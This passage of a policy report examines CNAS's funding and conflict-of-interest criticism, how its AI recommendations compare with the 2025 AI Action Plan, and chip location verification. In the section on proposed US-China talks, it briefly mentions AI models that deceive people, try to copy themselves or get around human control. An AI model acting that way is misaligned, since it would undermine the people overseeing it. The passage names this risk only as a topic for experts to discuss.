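The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, gave $100,000 in 2023 for unofficial talks on AI between experts from rival nuclear-armed states, according to the page *Center for a New American Security Inc* in the grants database Grantable. In June 2024 the foundation renewed its support for work on quantum technology and for dialogues with China and Russia about military AI, including a shared glossary.

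CNAS publishes a list of all its donors every year, in bands rather than exact sums. Its donors between October 2024 and September 2025 included:

- *$500,000 or more:* Amazon, Coefficient Giving, the arms maker Northrop Grumman and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.
- *$250,000 to $499,999:* the Carnegie Corporation, the Japanese embassy and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. A company called DALHAP Investments gave through the RAND Corporation.
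- *$100,000 to $249,999:* Google, Meta, Intel, Qualcomm, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the drone maker Anduril, Lockheed Martin, Founders Pledge and Taiwan's representative office.
- *$50,000 to $99,999:* Nvidia, Microsoft, Boeing and Scale AI, which supplies training data.

The list does not match donations to projects, so it does not show how much of Amazon's or Northrop's money paid for AI research. It does show that CNAS takes money from companies that sell AI, a foundation worried about AI's dangers and a Pentagon office that buys AI, and these donors often want different things.

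The Founders Pledge grant is the best-documented example of what a donor's money can do. A Founders Pledge representative attended the resulting workshop at CNAS in 2023, along with serving officials from the Defense and State Departments, military officers and staff from leading AI laboratories. The workshop began with an off-the-record dinner with a senior US official. It then covered a draft paper on rules for drones and uncrewed ships, which compared the wording of existing US-Chinese agreements. One 2014 agreement defines "military vessel" by reference to two other texts, in a way that seems to exclude uncrewed ships.

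The participants then played out a crisis set in 2030. China is holding live-fire exercises near the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of autonomous systems. Each group had to imagine how the crisis might develop with different confidence-building measures already in place.

Founders Pledge valued CNAS's "strong convening power", and its representative thought that many of the relevant decision-makers were in the room. The money therefore bought access as well as research, but it did not bring quick results. The Political Declaration, which the State Department revised that autumn, still had no rules for encounters between rival forces. Horowitz and Scharre had already discussed an incidents agreement in 2021, so the money did not buy a new opinion.

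### The 2021 criticism and CNAS's reply

In February 2021 the Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that monitors federal appointments, published a report identifying 29 defence companies among CNAS's donors. Northrop Grumman was by far the largest donor among them. The Center for International Policy had earlier compared 50 think tanks and found that CNAS received the most money from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019.

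The strongest conflict-of-interest criticism concerns particular products. A 2018 CNAS report suggested that the Air Force buy 50 to 75 more B-21 bombers. Revolving Door Project's *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021) estimated that this would bring in $33–49 billion for the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, and said that the CNAS report had not disclosed the company's donations to CNAS.

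The United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the international rules on missile and drone exports. CNAS cleared the text with the Emirati embassy and then used some of the findings in a public report, which urged the Trump administration to "loosen restrictions on drone exports". The public report did not mention the payment.

In Responsible Statecraft, Brett Heinz, a co-author of the criticism, added an example about oil. In 2015 Rosenberg co-wrote a CNAS report that favoured ending the US ban on crude oil exports, and Flournoy made the same case to the Senate. Neither disclosed that BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell funded CNAS. The Quincy Institute, which publishes Responsible Statecraft, opposes much of the interventionist foreign policy that CNAS authors support, so the article is partly an argument about policy, though its factual claims about disclosure do not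 depend on that argument.

CNAS's leaders had long acknowledged that funding could bias its work. Flournoy said in 2014 that "every funder has intent" and that a think tank has to keep that bias out of its analysis. Campbell had made a stronger claim when Senator Jim Webb questioned him, saying that none of CNAS's publications "ever touches on anything that these companies worked on", according to Wikipedia's article on CNAS. That claim is hard to defend for CNAS's later work, given the bomber report.

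When Heinz asked for comment, a CNAS spokesman said the center took no institutional positions and applied its Intellectual Independence Policy to all its research. He also pointed to its public list of donors. CNAS still says that it keeps "sole editorial direction and control" over its publications and that it names every donor once a year.

The reply answers only part of the criticism. A donor list helps journalists who look for it, but someone reading a report about bombers also needs to know that the bombers' manufacturer funds the publisher. CNAS was more open about its main AI funder, naming Open Philanthropy when it announced the AI safety project in 2022.

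### Attacks on safety-minded donors

From late 2023, critics paid more attention to foundations worried about catastrophic risk. That October, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through another organisation. People he interviewed feared the fellows would draw attention away from harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that requiring licences for advanced models would protect established laboratories from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

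Bordelon's later story and Senator Cruz's letter made similar complaints about RAND. The charge is relevant to CNAS because Fist and colleagues recommended licences in July 2023, a year after the first large grant. Licences would have burdened the leading laboratories first, but a newcomer with less money might have found compliance harder to afford. Fist and colleagues also suggested a rising threshold, which would have eased this problem.

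Other critics object to paid policy work in general. An opinion article in UnHerd calls "AI innovation" the issue best suited to a "think-tank racket" and names Flournoy as someone who benefits. The writer objects to commercial money, whereas Bordelon's sources worried about philanthropy.

### Whether the AI advice followed the money

Open Philanthropy wanted work on potential risks from advanced AI, and CNAS researchers then proposed compute thresholds, safety tests and licences for frontier models, which closely fit that aim. Before 2022 the technology program had published more on alliances and export controls. The grant probably explains part of this change, although ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also drew many researchers without such funding to the subject.

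A donor can have this effect without changing anybody's mind. Scharre was writing about accidents with military AI before the large grants arrived, and a foundation that shares his worries has good reason to pay him to write more, which leads to more research on that subject and less on others. Heinz likewise asked whether defence companies fund CNAS because they already agree with it or whether their money shapes its views.

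Advice that would cost a donor money is better evidence of independence. In 2023 Fist and colleagues proposed that cloud companies check the identity of their largest customers. Amazon, the world's biggest cloud provider, was a donor by 2021. The checks would have had a modest cost because they would have covered so few customers.

Fist and Grunewald's chip registry would have meant paperwork and inspections for Nvidia's foreign customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked the government in July 2023 not to restrict sales to China any further. Both Nvidia and the association gave money to CNAS in 2024–2025, though neither was necessarily a donor when Fist and Grunewald wrote.

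An older example involves Northrop Grumman, which builds the B-21 bomber. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre discussed a ban on uncrewed nuclear bombers but did not endorse it. Such a ban could have restricted the B-21, which the Air Force had designed so that it might one day fly without a crew. Discussing the ban is weaker evidence of independence from funders than firmly recommending it would have been.

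Other CNAS publications suited the chip companies. Rasser's 2020 report and the October 2023 Foreign Policy article both warned that export controls could hurt American companies, but both also gave security reasons that do not depend on the industry's profits. Fist was also calling for stricter enforcement in October 2023, which would be hard to explain if chip companies dictated CNAS's advice.

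Government money is easier to overlook, but an agency can pay for a study of a policy it already favours and then cite the result as outside support. The Air Force paid for Miller's 2022 report on chips. The Pentagon's AI office was one of CNAS's four largest donors in 2024–2025, and CNAS researchers advise the Pentagon on military AI.

The Emirati case is the clearest because The Intercept obtained evidence of the payment in 2017. Nobody has published similar documents about CNAS's work on AI.

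## Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its main AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025. David Feith had left the White House three months earlier, and no public record shows anyone from CNAS drafting the text. But CNAS researchers had sent the White House 17 recommendations in March, and the plan fully or partly matches 12 of them. Other organisations had given most of the same advice, and the administration left out the ideas that only CNAS researchers seem to have proposed.

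### The call for advice

On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Officials had 180 days to write the plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*.

OSTP, the White House science office, led the consultation, as it had the 2023 one that Fist and colleagues answered. It issued its request for information on 6 February, according to Carter and Teran's *Public Comment*. The deadline was 15 March, and the House Science Committee (2026) reports more than 10,000 public comments. OSTP put them online on 24 April, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Advances Development of New Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing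 research, planned to consider them again when it updated the national plan for AI research.

American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* found five themes that overlapped across organisations' responses, including export controls, infrastructure and security. Chilukuri and colleagues covered all three in the CNAS response and included a section on AI and biology, as did several specialist groups. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asked for safeguards against the misuse of AI in the life sciences.

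### Dean Ball's account

Dean Ball, a senior policy adviser at OSTP, wrote most of the plan. He described the work after leaving the government, in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He had come from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he recalled that people about to join the administration contacted him after reading an article of policy advice he had published soon after the 2024 election.

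Ball's timetable left little room for outside advice. He joined OSTP in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, and by late April the draft was about 75 percent similar to the published version. Reading 10,000 comments at one a minute would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Ball said he had done most of the research for the plan before entering the White House. But OSTP had been responsible for the plan since January, so his colleagues may have read the CNAS response before he arrived.

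Ball used some of the comments. He found many very helpful and a small number extremely useful, citing specific proposals on electricity for data centres as an example. Groups representing dairy farmers showed him problems he would never have considered, but he left out a section on agriculture because he was confident in too few proposals. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a Lawfare podcast, he said the drafters had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public to keep the plan short and focused.

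Other officials could suggest changes to the draft between late April and July. Ball sent each agency the parts that concerned it, and the Commerce Department received nearly all of it. He compared this to running 20 to 40 separate reviews at once. White House offices received the whole text about a month before publication. A CNAS researcher with a contact at the Commerce Department could have suggested a change at this stage, but nobody has reported such a case.

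Ball did not mention CNAS in the *Statecraft* interview, but he did mention Tim Fist, who was by then at the Institute for Progress (IFP) and still a CNAS adjunct. Fist wanted the government to offer public land for data centres and demand better cybersecurity in return. Ball was wary of making the federal government a landlord and said he had wanted to "turn down the volume" on federal land. The plan includes the land but not Fist's condition. IFP staff produce *Statecraft*, so it was natural for IFP's ideas to come up. The interviewer never asked which think tanks had helped, so Ball's silence about CNAS is weak evidence either way.

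Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reports that Ball left in August 2025 and joined OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had also answered the request for information, but its later hiring of Ball is not evidence that its response shaped the plan.

### The 17 recommendations beside the plan

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Together they contain more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. The table sets the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) beside the CNAS response's own summary of its recommendations, and applies this rule:

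- *Full*: the plan tells agencies to do what the summary line describes, even if it omits details from the body of the response.
- *Partial*: it covers only part of the line.
- *None*: no action in the plan does what the line describes.

The last column relies mainly on Just Security's side-by-side excerpts from the responses of CNAS, Georgetown's CSET, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Because these are excerpts, some organisations may have given advice that the table does not credit to them.

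| CNAS recommendation, March 2025 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Match | Similar advice or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-track secure AI infrastructure | Faster permits, federal land, no equipment from adversaries | Full | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, IFP |
| Attract AI talent from around the world | Training for American workers; no measure on foreign talent | None | Google |
| Develop a strategy for promoting US AI globally | Export packages of chips, models and software | Full | CSET, OpenAI |
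| Remove censorship from Chinese open models | Test Chinese models for censorship | Partial | None known for removal |
| Set up a President's Council on AI | No such body | None | None known |
| Improve controls on AI chips | Stronger enforcement, including a look at location verification | Full | Anthropic, CSET |
| Raise security requirements for AI labs and data centres | Help for developers; new standards only for military and intelligence data centres | Partial | Anthropic, Google, IFP |
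| Keep assessing open-weight models and be able to protect sensitive capabilities | Support for open models; security tests of frontier models in general | Partial | Anthropic, which wanted export limits on some weights |
| Strengthen the government's capacity to understand AI | Tests by CAISI; recruitment of AI researchers | Full | Anthropic, OpenAI, CSET, Google |
| Use federal expertise for agile, pro-innovation risk management | Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations; places to try out new AI tools | Full | Google |
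| Promote research on robustness and reliability | A research programme on interpretability, control and robustness | Full | CSET and Google, in part |
| Hold regular talks with China on AI security | No talks; counter Chinese influence in international bodies | None | None known |
| Improve screening at cloud laboratories and gene-synthesis companies | Screening of DNA orders, but not of cloud laboratories | Partial | Trump's May 2025 order, on DNA |
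| Make biodefence investments faster and more adaptable | No measure | None | Unclear |
| Issue a political declaration on AI in biotechnology | No measure | None | None known |
| Research safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons | Tests for the danger, but no dedicated research | Partial | NTI |
| Speed up military adoption of AI | Training, a virtual proving ground, automation of routine work | Full | Anthropic, CSET |

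The plan fully matches seven items, partially matches five and omits five. Some of these classifications are debatable. The security item could count as a full match, because Chilukuri and colleagues mainly wanted agencies to work with companies. The infrastructure item could count as partial, because the plan lacks the special zones they proposed. Neither change would alter the combined total of 12 full and partial matches.

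The recommendations that the plan fully matched were also the least specific. A plan with more than 90 actions was likely to include something on military AI and something on data centres, regardless of who submitted recommendations. In its own response, Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, develop national security tests, help laboratories with security, speed up permits, use AI across federal agencies and study its effects on the economy. The plan contains something close to all six. CNAS's score is therefore weak evidence that it influenced the plan.

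### Chinese models and censorship

The most unusual CNAS proposal that the plan adopted, at least in part, concerned Chinese open models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. Chinese rules require such models to respect "core socialist values", and the models avoid or distort some political subjects. Chilukuri and colleagues suggested that the United States quickly release versions of the leading Chinese models with the censorship removed. This is possible because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further to change its answers. They hoped these versions would make the Chinese originals less attractive abroad.

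Under a more modest measure in the plan, CAISI is to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". A software company in Kenya can learn from such tests that a free Chinese model is unreliable on Taiwan, but the tests do not give it another free model to use.

Others had tested Chinese models before the plan. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* says that the newsletter had evaluated them since early 2023. American Edge Project's *Democratic vs. Authoritarian AI Models* (December 2024) compared three Chinese models with American ones, for example Alibaba's Qwen2 with Meta's Llama 3.1. The administration thus adopted an existing practice and left out the step that only CNAS is known to have proposed.

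Michael Depp of CNAS commented on this item the day the plan came out. He called the tests "a great first step" and said the government should also support companies, nonprofits and hobbyists who release Chinese models with the censorship removed. He then wrote, "This mirrors a recommendation we submitted to the Trump administration in March". "This" more naturally refers to the additional support, which the plan lacks, than to the plan itself. On either reading, he noted a similarity and did not claim that officials had taken the idea from CNAS.

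### Infrastructure, security and research

CNAS and IFP both proposed "special compute zones" for AI infrastructure, and Fist's affiliation with both may explain the shared name. In the CNAS version, by Chilukuri and colleagues, federal, state and local authorities would align their rules so that companies could build data centres faster. Each of IFP's zones would be able to hold clusters that use at least five gigawatts of power. OpenAI called its version "AI Economic Zones". The plan calls for faster environmental permits across the country and for agencies to look for suitable federal land, but it does not include the zones under any name.

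CNAS and IFP also both argued that AI companies need government help with security because a company that spends heavily on protection may fall behind its close competitors, and few could keep out hackers backed by the Chinese state anyway. Chilukuri and colleagues wanted the National Security Agency to help the laboratories, and wanted NIST to develop standards for protecting model weights. The plan assigns the job of helping developers to the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies. Its new data centre standards apply only to centres that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, as Ball confirmed. Anthropic had asked for a similar partnership, so this is a *shared proposal*.

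Chilukuri and colleagues suggested that BIS review its chip controls quarterly instead of annually, and that Congress increase the bureau's budget. The plan includes neither proposal. It focuses on catching smugglers and adds controls on the subsystems of chip-making machines. In March, the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, had asked for controls on "upstream components", and Chris Miller had recommended controls on component parts in his 2022 report for CNAS.

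The research item is a closer match. The plan directs DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on why models give particular answers, how to control them, and how to make them withstand deliberate attacks. CSET had asked for benchmarks for resistance to such attacks, and Google had asked for research on safety benchmarks and safeguards. CNAS experts sent OSTP more advice on research in *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), but only in June, well after Ball had finished his first draft.

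CNAS authors had moved closer to the administration's position on open-weight models before it published its plan. In 2023 Scharre had favoured export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. In March 2025 he and his co-authors asked the government to keep assessing the risks and to make sure it could protect highly sensitive capabilities if any emerged. They also wanted the United States to stay ahead in open models. The plan supports open models and lets developers decide whether to publish them.

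### The AI Safety Institute under a new name

Biden's AI Safety Institute looked vulnerable after Trump took office, because he had revoked the order behind it and his officials disliked talk of safety. Chilukuri and colleagues asked the administration to make the institute a "hub of AI expertise" for the whole government. They also wanted it to keep carrying out Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Anthropic wanted to preserve the institute, CSET wanted to strengthen it, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted to keep it but change its focus. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single point of contact between AI companies and the government.

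In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That month the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still described its future as uncertain. The Action Plan settled the matter by naming CAISI in at least 16 different actions, which fall into four main groups:

- *American models.* CAISI leads tests of frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, in partnership with their developers.
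- *Foreign models.* It looks for censorship, hidden "backdoors" and other security flaws in the AI systems of adversaries, and compares their abilities with those of American systems.
- *Help for other agencies.* It publishes guidance on evaluating AI and brings federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year.
- *Security and emergencies.* It works on data centre standards, on sharing information about threats and on plans for responding when AI systems fail.

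The work on foreign models is the biggest change in emphasis from the Biden years, while the tests of American models continue what the institute was already doing. This role fits the "hub" in the CNAS response well, but it also fits what Anthropic and CSET wanted, so the finding is again *shared proposal*. A research institute, two AI companies and several think tanks all asked to keep the office in some form. CNAS's support may have helped, but the office would probably have survived without it.

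The plan gave CAISI more work without more money. Ball said the drafters had avoided proposals to move agency budgets around and chose actions that agencies could take with their existing resources. CNAS researchers returned to the problem in November in a report on preparing for AI risks, which included an appendix on CAISI's funding (CNAS, 2025).

### DNA orders and automated laboratories

The plan's biosecurity section deals mostly with companies that make custom DNA. Any institution that receives federal research money must buy from companies that check both the genetic sequence and the customer. The government is to enforce this and no longer rely on buyers' promises. OSTP is also to help the companies share data on suspicious customers. Without this sharing, someone could divide the sequence of a dangerous virus among several companies, none of which would see the whole order.

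Chilukuri and colleagues had asked for better gene synthesis screening, which was already federal policy. Trump's May 2025 order on the screening framework also called for a legislative proposal within 180 days to cover laboratories without federal funding, according to *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Without such a law, these laboratories can still buy from companies that do not screen orders. ARI urged the administration to press Congress to pass one.

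CNAS's response also covered cloud laboratories, where customers run experiments on automated equipment over the internet. In 2023, when researchers connected GPT-4 to an automated laboratory, Fist and colleagues described the danger that a person without training could use the machines to do work that used to require a skilled chemist or biologist. The plan tells agencies to invest in cloud laboratories for fields including biology, but none of its actions requires the laboratories to check their customers. The administration may therefore have increased the risk that concerned CNAS's researchers.

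### What the plan left out

Three of the five omissions fit the administration's wider politics. Chilukuri and colleagues wanted faster visas for AI researchers. They also wanted to add AI jobs to Schedule A, a Labor Department list of occupations with proven shortages. Employers can hire foreigners for listed jobs without the usual search for American candidates. The plan instead proposes training Americans, as part of what it calls a "worker-first" agenda. Google's similar advice on immigration also had no effect.

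For the proposed talks with China, Chilukuri and colleagues wanted to turn Biden's working group, which had met only twice with few results, into a group of technical experts. The experts would discuss problems such as models that deceive people, try to copy themselves or get around human control, and would avoid disputes over human rights and disinformation. A CNAS commentary in The Diplomat (2024) had already argued that the two countries could share methods for testing civilian AI.

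Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a weakness of technical groups in its discussion of a coming US-Chinese dialogue on AI safety. In both governments, the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to decide anything. Experts might agree on how to test for deception and then find that neither government would require the tests. Even so, they could learn what the other side considers dangerous, which would be of some use in a crisis. The Action Plan mentions China mainly as a rival to keep out of standards bodies and away from American chips.

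Chilukuri and colleagues modeled their proposed declaration on biotechnology on the Political Declaration on military AI. They thought principles agreed early could shape the technology even in countries that refused to sign. The Action Plan criticizes "vague 'codes of conduct'" in international bodies, which comes close to rejecting the whole approach. Depp pointed out in July that the United States had itself proposed many such codes, including the Political Declaration. He saw the passage as a sharper statement of old American doubts about global rules. That understates the change, since the Trump administration later voted against a UN resolution on military AI similar to one the United States had supported in 2024.

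The other two omissions, the President's Council and the biodefence investments, have no such obvious political explanation. Five ideas would have been good evidence of influence if they had appeared in the plan, because no other response is known to have proposed them: the Council, the altered Chinese models, the technical talks, the biotechnology declaration and the quarterly reviews of chip controls. The finding for all five is *not adopted*.

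### Reactions at CNAS

In comments CNAS published on release day, its researchers mostly approved of the plan, and none claimed credit for it. Caleb Withers, a co-author of the March response, said it had been unclear whether CAISI would survive. He hoped the plan would help it attract talent and work with companies "with renewed confidence". Janet Egan, another co-author, welcomed government help with security but thought that "mandatory requirements may ultimately be needed", a view closer to the March advice than to the plan.

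Chilukuri saw two of CNAS's interests in the plan. He praised the export packages because Huawei had often beaten Western companies by selling equipment, financing and support together, and he cited CNAS case studies of Chinese technology in Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya. He also liked the proposal to regularly compare how fast the United States and its rivals adopt AI, since he had written in 2024 about the need for such comparisons. He did not suggest in either case that officials had read his work.

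The criticism came mainly from the economics program and was about allies. The plan threatens to use tariffs and the foreign direct product rule against countries that supply China with goods the United States restricts. Emily Kilcrease, who had questioned Estevez about that rule in 2022, wanted more rewards for countries that cooperate, such as faster export licences. Geoffrey Gertz thought the administration's trade policy had made partners doubt they could trust Washington. Ruby Scanlon of the technology program supported controls on subsystems only if the government designed them precisely and with allies, much the same conditions Rasser had set out in 2020.

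Two younger researchers wanted the plan to go further. Morgan Peirce said that agencies and companies should write and rehearse joint plans, in addition to sharing information about cyber threats. Sam Howell wanted the government to watch China's work on AI and biology for signs of new weapons.

### Carrying out the plan

Ball called the plan a "should" document with no "shalls". Agencies do not have to follow it, and he expected the work of carrying it out to be harder than the writing. It helped that Trump signed three executive orders on the same day, which do bind agencies, as IAPP's *AI in every home* explains. By late 2026 the government had acted on at least five of the 12 matched items:

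- *Infrastructure.* One of the three orders speeds up permits for data centres. In September 2025 the Energy Department invited companies to build AI data centres on the land of the Idaho National Laboratory. Each proposal had to include a security plan, a condition in the spirit of the one Fist wanted.
- *Promoting American AI.* Another of the orders supports the export packages.
- *Tests of Chinese models.* At the end of September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which covered their security and their use of Communist Party narratives.
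- *Federal expertise.* By August 2026 companies could voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).
- *Military adoption.* Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

Most of these are first steps. An order to speed up permits does not show that anyone has built a data centre sooner, and the June memorandum is an instruction whose results will take longer to appear. Agencies' progress on robustness research, DNA screening and security help for AI companies is less clear. In January 2026 the House Science Committee was still asking how OSTP coordinated the agencies' work.

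CNAS researchers were dissatisfied with the work on Chinese AI. In June 2026, a report by CNAS (2026) described the plan's measures as only "some initial direction". By August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 had become popular with programmers, and officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. That month, an article by CNAS (2026) opposed a ban and called for a better "evidence base" on the risks, which CAISI's tests were supposed to provide. Axios reported that the administration was still negotiating any limits on the use of Chinese models.

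## Chip tracking and chip sales to China under Trump

The Action Plan called for stricter enforcement against chip smugglers and for more exports of American AI. CNAS authors had worked since 2023 on ways to find out where exported chips end up, and by late 2026 a bill in Congress and a tool from Nvidia had similar aims. On exports, a CNAS researcher advised the administration to rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips, but the administration kept approving sales.

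### How a chip can show where it is

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the small think tank of Fist's co-author Erich Grunewald. It defines location verification as a secure check, usually a cryptographic one, that a chip's reported location is genuine. Most designs rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, signed so that the chip can tell who sent it.
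2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the answer.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the right key produced the answer, and notes how long the round trip took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, is the greatest distance the chip can be from the server.

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, or 5 each way, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels about 300,000 km a second. Light in optical fibre is a third slower, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. An inspector worried about cheating would use the larger figure, because a smuggler might have a faster link than fibre. Even with that limit, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China.

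The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports such checks, says they can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). For a single server to set that limit over fibre, it would have to receive the chip's reply within 0.8 milliseconds of sending its request. It would therefore need to be near the chip and have a very direct connection.

A slow response proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be in China or in the right building with a poor connection. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or stolen. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting it over the internet from an approved data centre in Malaysia.

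The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They suggest identifying each chip by its hardware traits instead, which worked up to 100 percent of the time in small tests.

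### From CNAS reports to the Action Plan

Three months after Fist and Grunewald proposed random inspections of exported chips, Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers suggested building enforcement into the chips. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) centres on an "operating licence", a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. If the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a required check, the licence would lapse and the chip would stop working.

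Aarne and his co-authors noted that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary features, but that manufacturers had not designed these to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. They estimated that leading companies could add that protection in 18 months to four years. As an incentive, they suggested that the Commerce Department promise companies that added the security features better access to export markets, possibly including lower-risk customers in China.

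Location verification is much less ambitious, since the chip only has to answer a message. According to the IAPS paper, which Aarne co-wrote, regulators could use location data to decide where to investigate, and could later lock smuggled chips remotely if on-chip controls existed. In December 2024, CNAS published *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper by Fist, Tao Burga and Chilukuri that dealt with the same lack of information about exported chips as the 2023 inspection plan.

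In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist updated their work on smuggling. According to CNAS's summary (2025), they concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" American restrictions. They estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In 2023 their best guess for that year had been hundreds of chips, or possibly a few thousand. If all 140,000 were H100s, that would be almost three times what the Diffusion Framework would have let a typical middle-group country import in three years. The range is so wide because smugglers' sales are not public, and the median is only a rough estimate.

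The Action Plan, released six weeks later, told officials to "explore" using location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but did not commit them to requiring it. The June paper is unlikely to be the source, because Dean Ball's draft of the plan was mostly complete by late April and members of Congress had introduced a bill on the subject in May. The two 2024 reports came early enough to have had an effect, but IAPS was promoting the same idea, and its staff had co-written some of CNAS's work on chips. The finding for location verification is therefore *shared proposal*.

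### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Republican Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

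Later drafts changed what counts as a mechanism. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, lists several:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular certificates from an American company that it still controls its chips
- signals to a trusted landmark server, as described above
- other methods that the Commerce Department approves.

An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) was stricter and would have required every covered chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification" within a year of enactment. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 again gave the department a choice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that the department could choose audits alone and that these need only be "periodic".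 An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips to fill the racks, which Fist and Grunewald's random inspections were meant to prevent.

The committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case gave the bill new urgency. In July the bill seemed likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Congress had still not enacted the chip bill in early December, when Rehman expected negotiators to publish the final text of the defence bill.

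None of the sponsors is known to have credited CNAS. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the bill "advances President Trump's AI Action Plan by implementing location verification". However, *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper by ASF and GeoComply in favour of such checks, cites CNAS's smuggling research in its footnotes. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it could profit if the checks became mandatory.

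### Objections from Nvidia and its allies

Opponents argued that location checks would make American chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the required features could give attackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips should have no backdoors or kill switches. Chinese regulators had just questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip, so the company had a commercial reason to reject any feature that resembled one.

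The CAIS Action Fund replied that a backdoor is hidden access, whereas the chip's owner would control this software and could see what it did. The software could use the channels through which Nvidia's customers already manage their chips. Under its text, the bill also does not require anything that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This answers Reber's main complaint, though any added software can have flaws. It also means the bill would not require the operating licences that Aarne, Fist and Withers had proposed, so their most distinctive idea counts as *not adopted*.

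The other objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

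Nvidia's own products have since weakened the objection. At the start of December 2026, the company announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS. The requirement does not cover many foreign buyers, and Nvidia could drop it later, which it could not do with a law.

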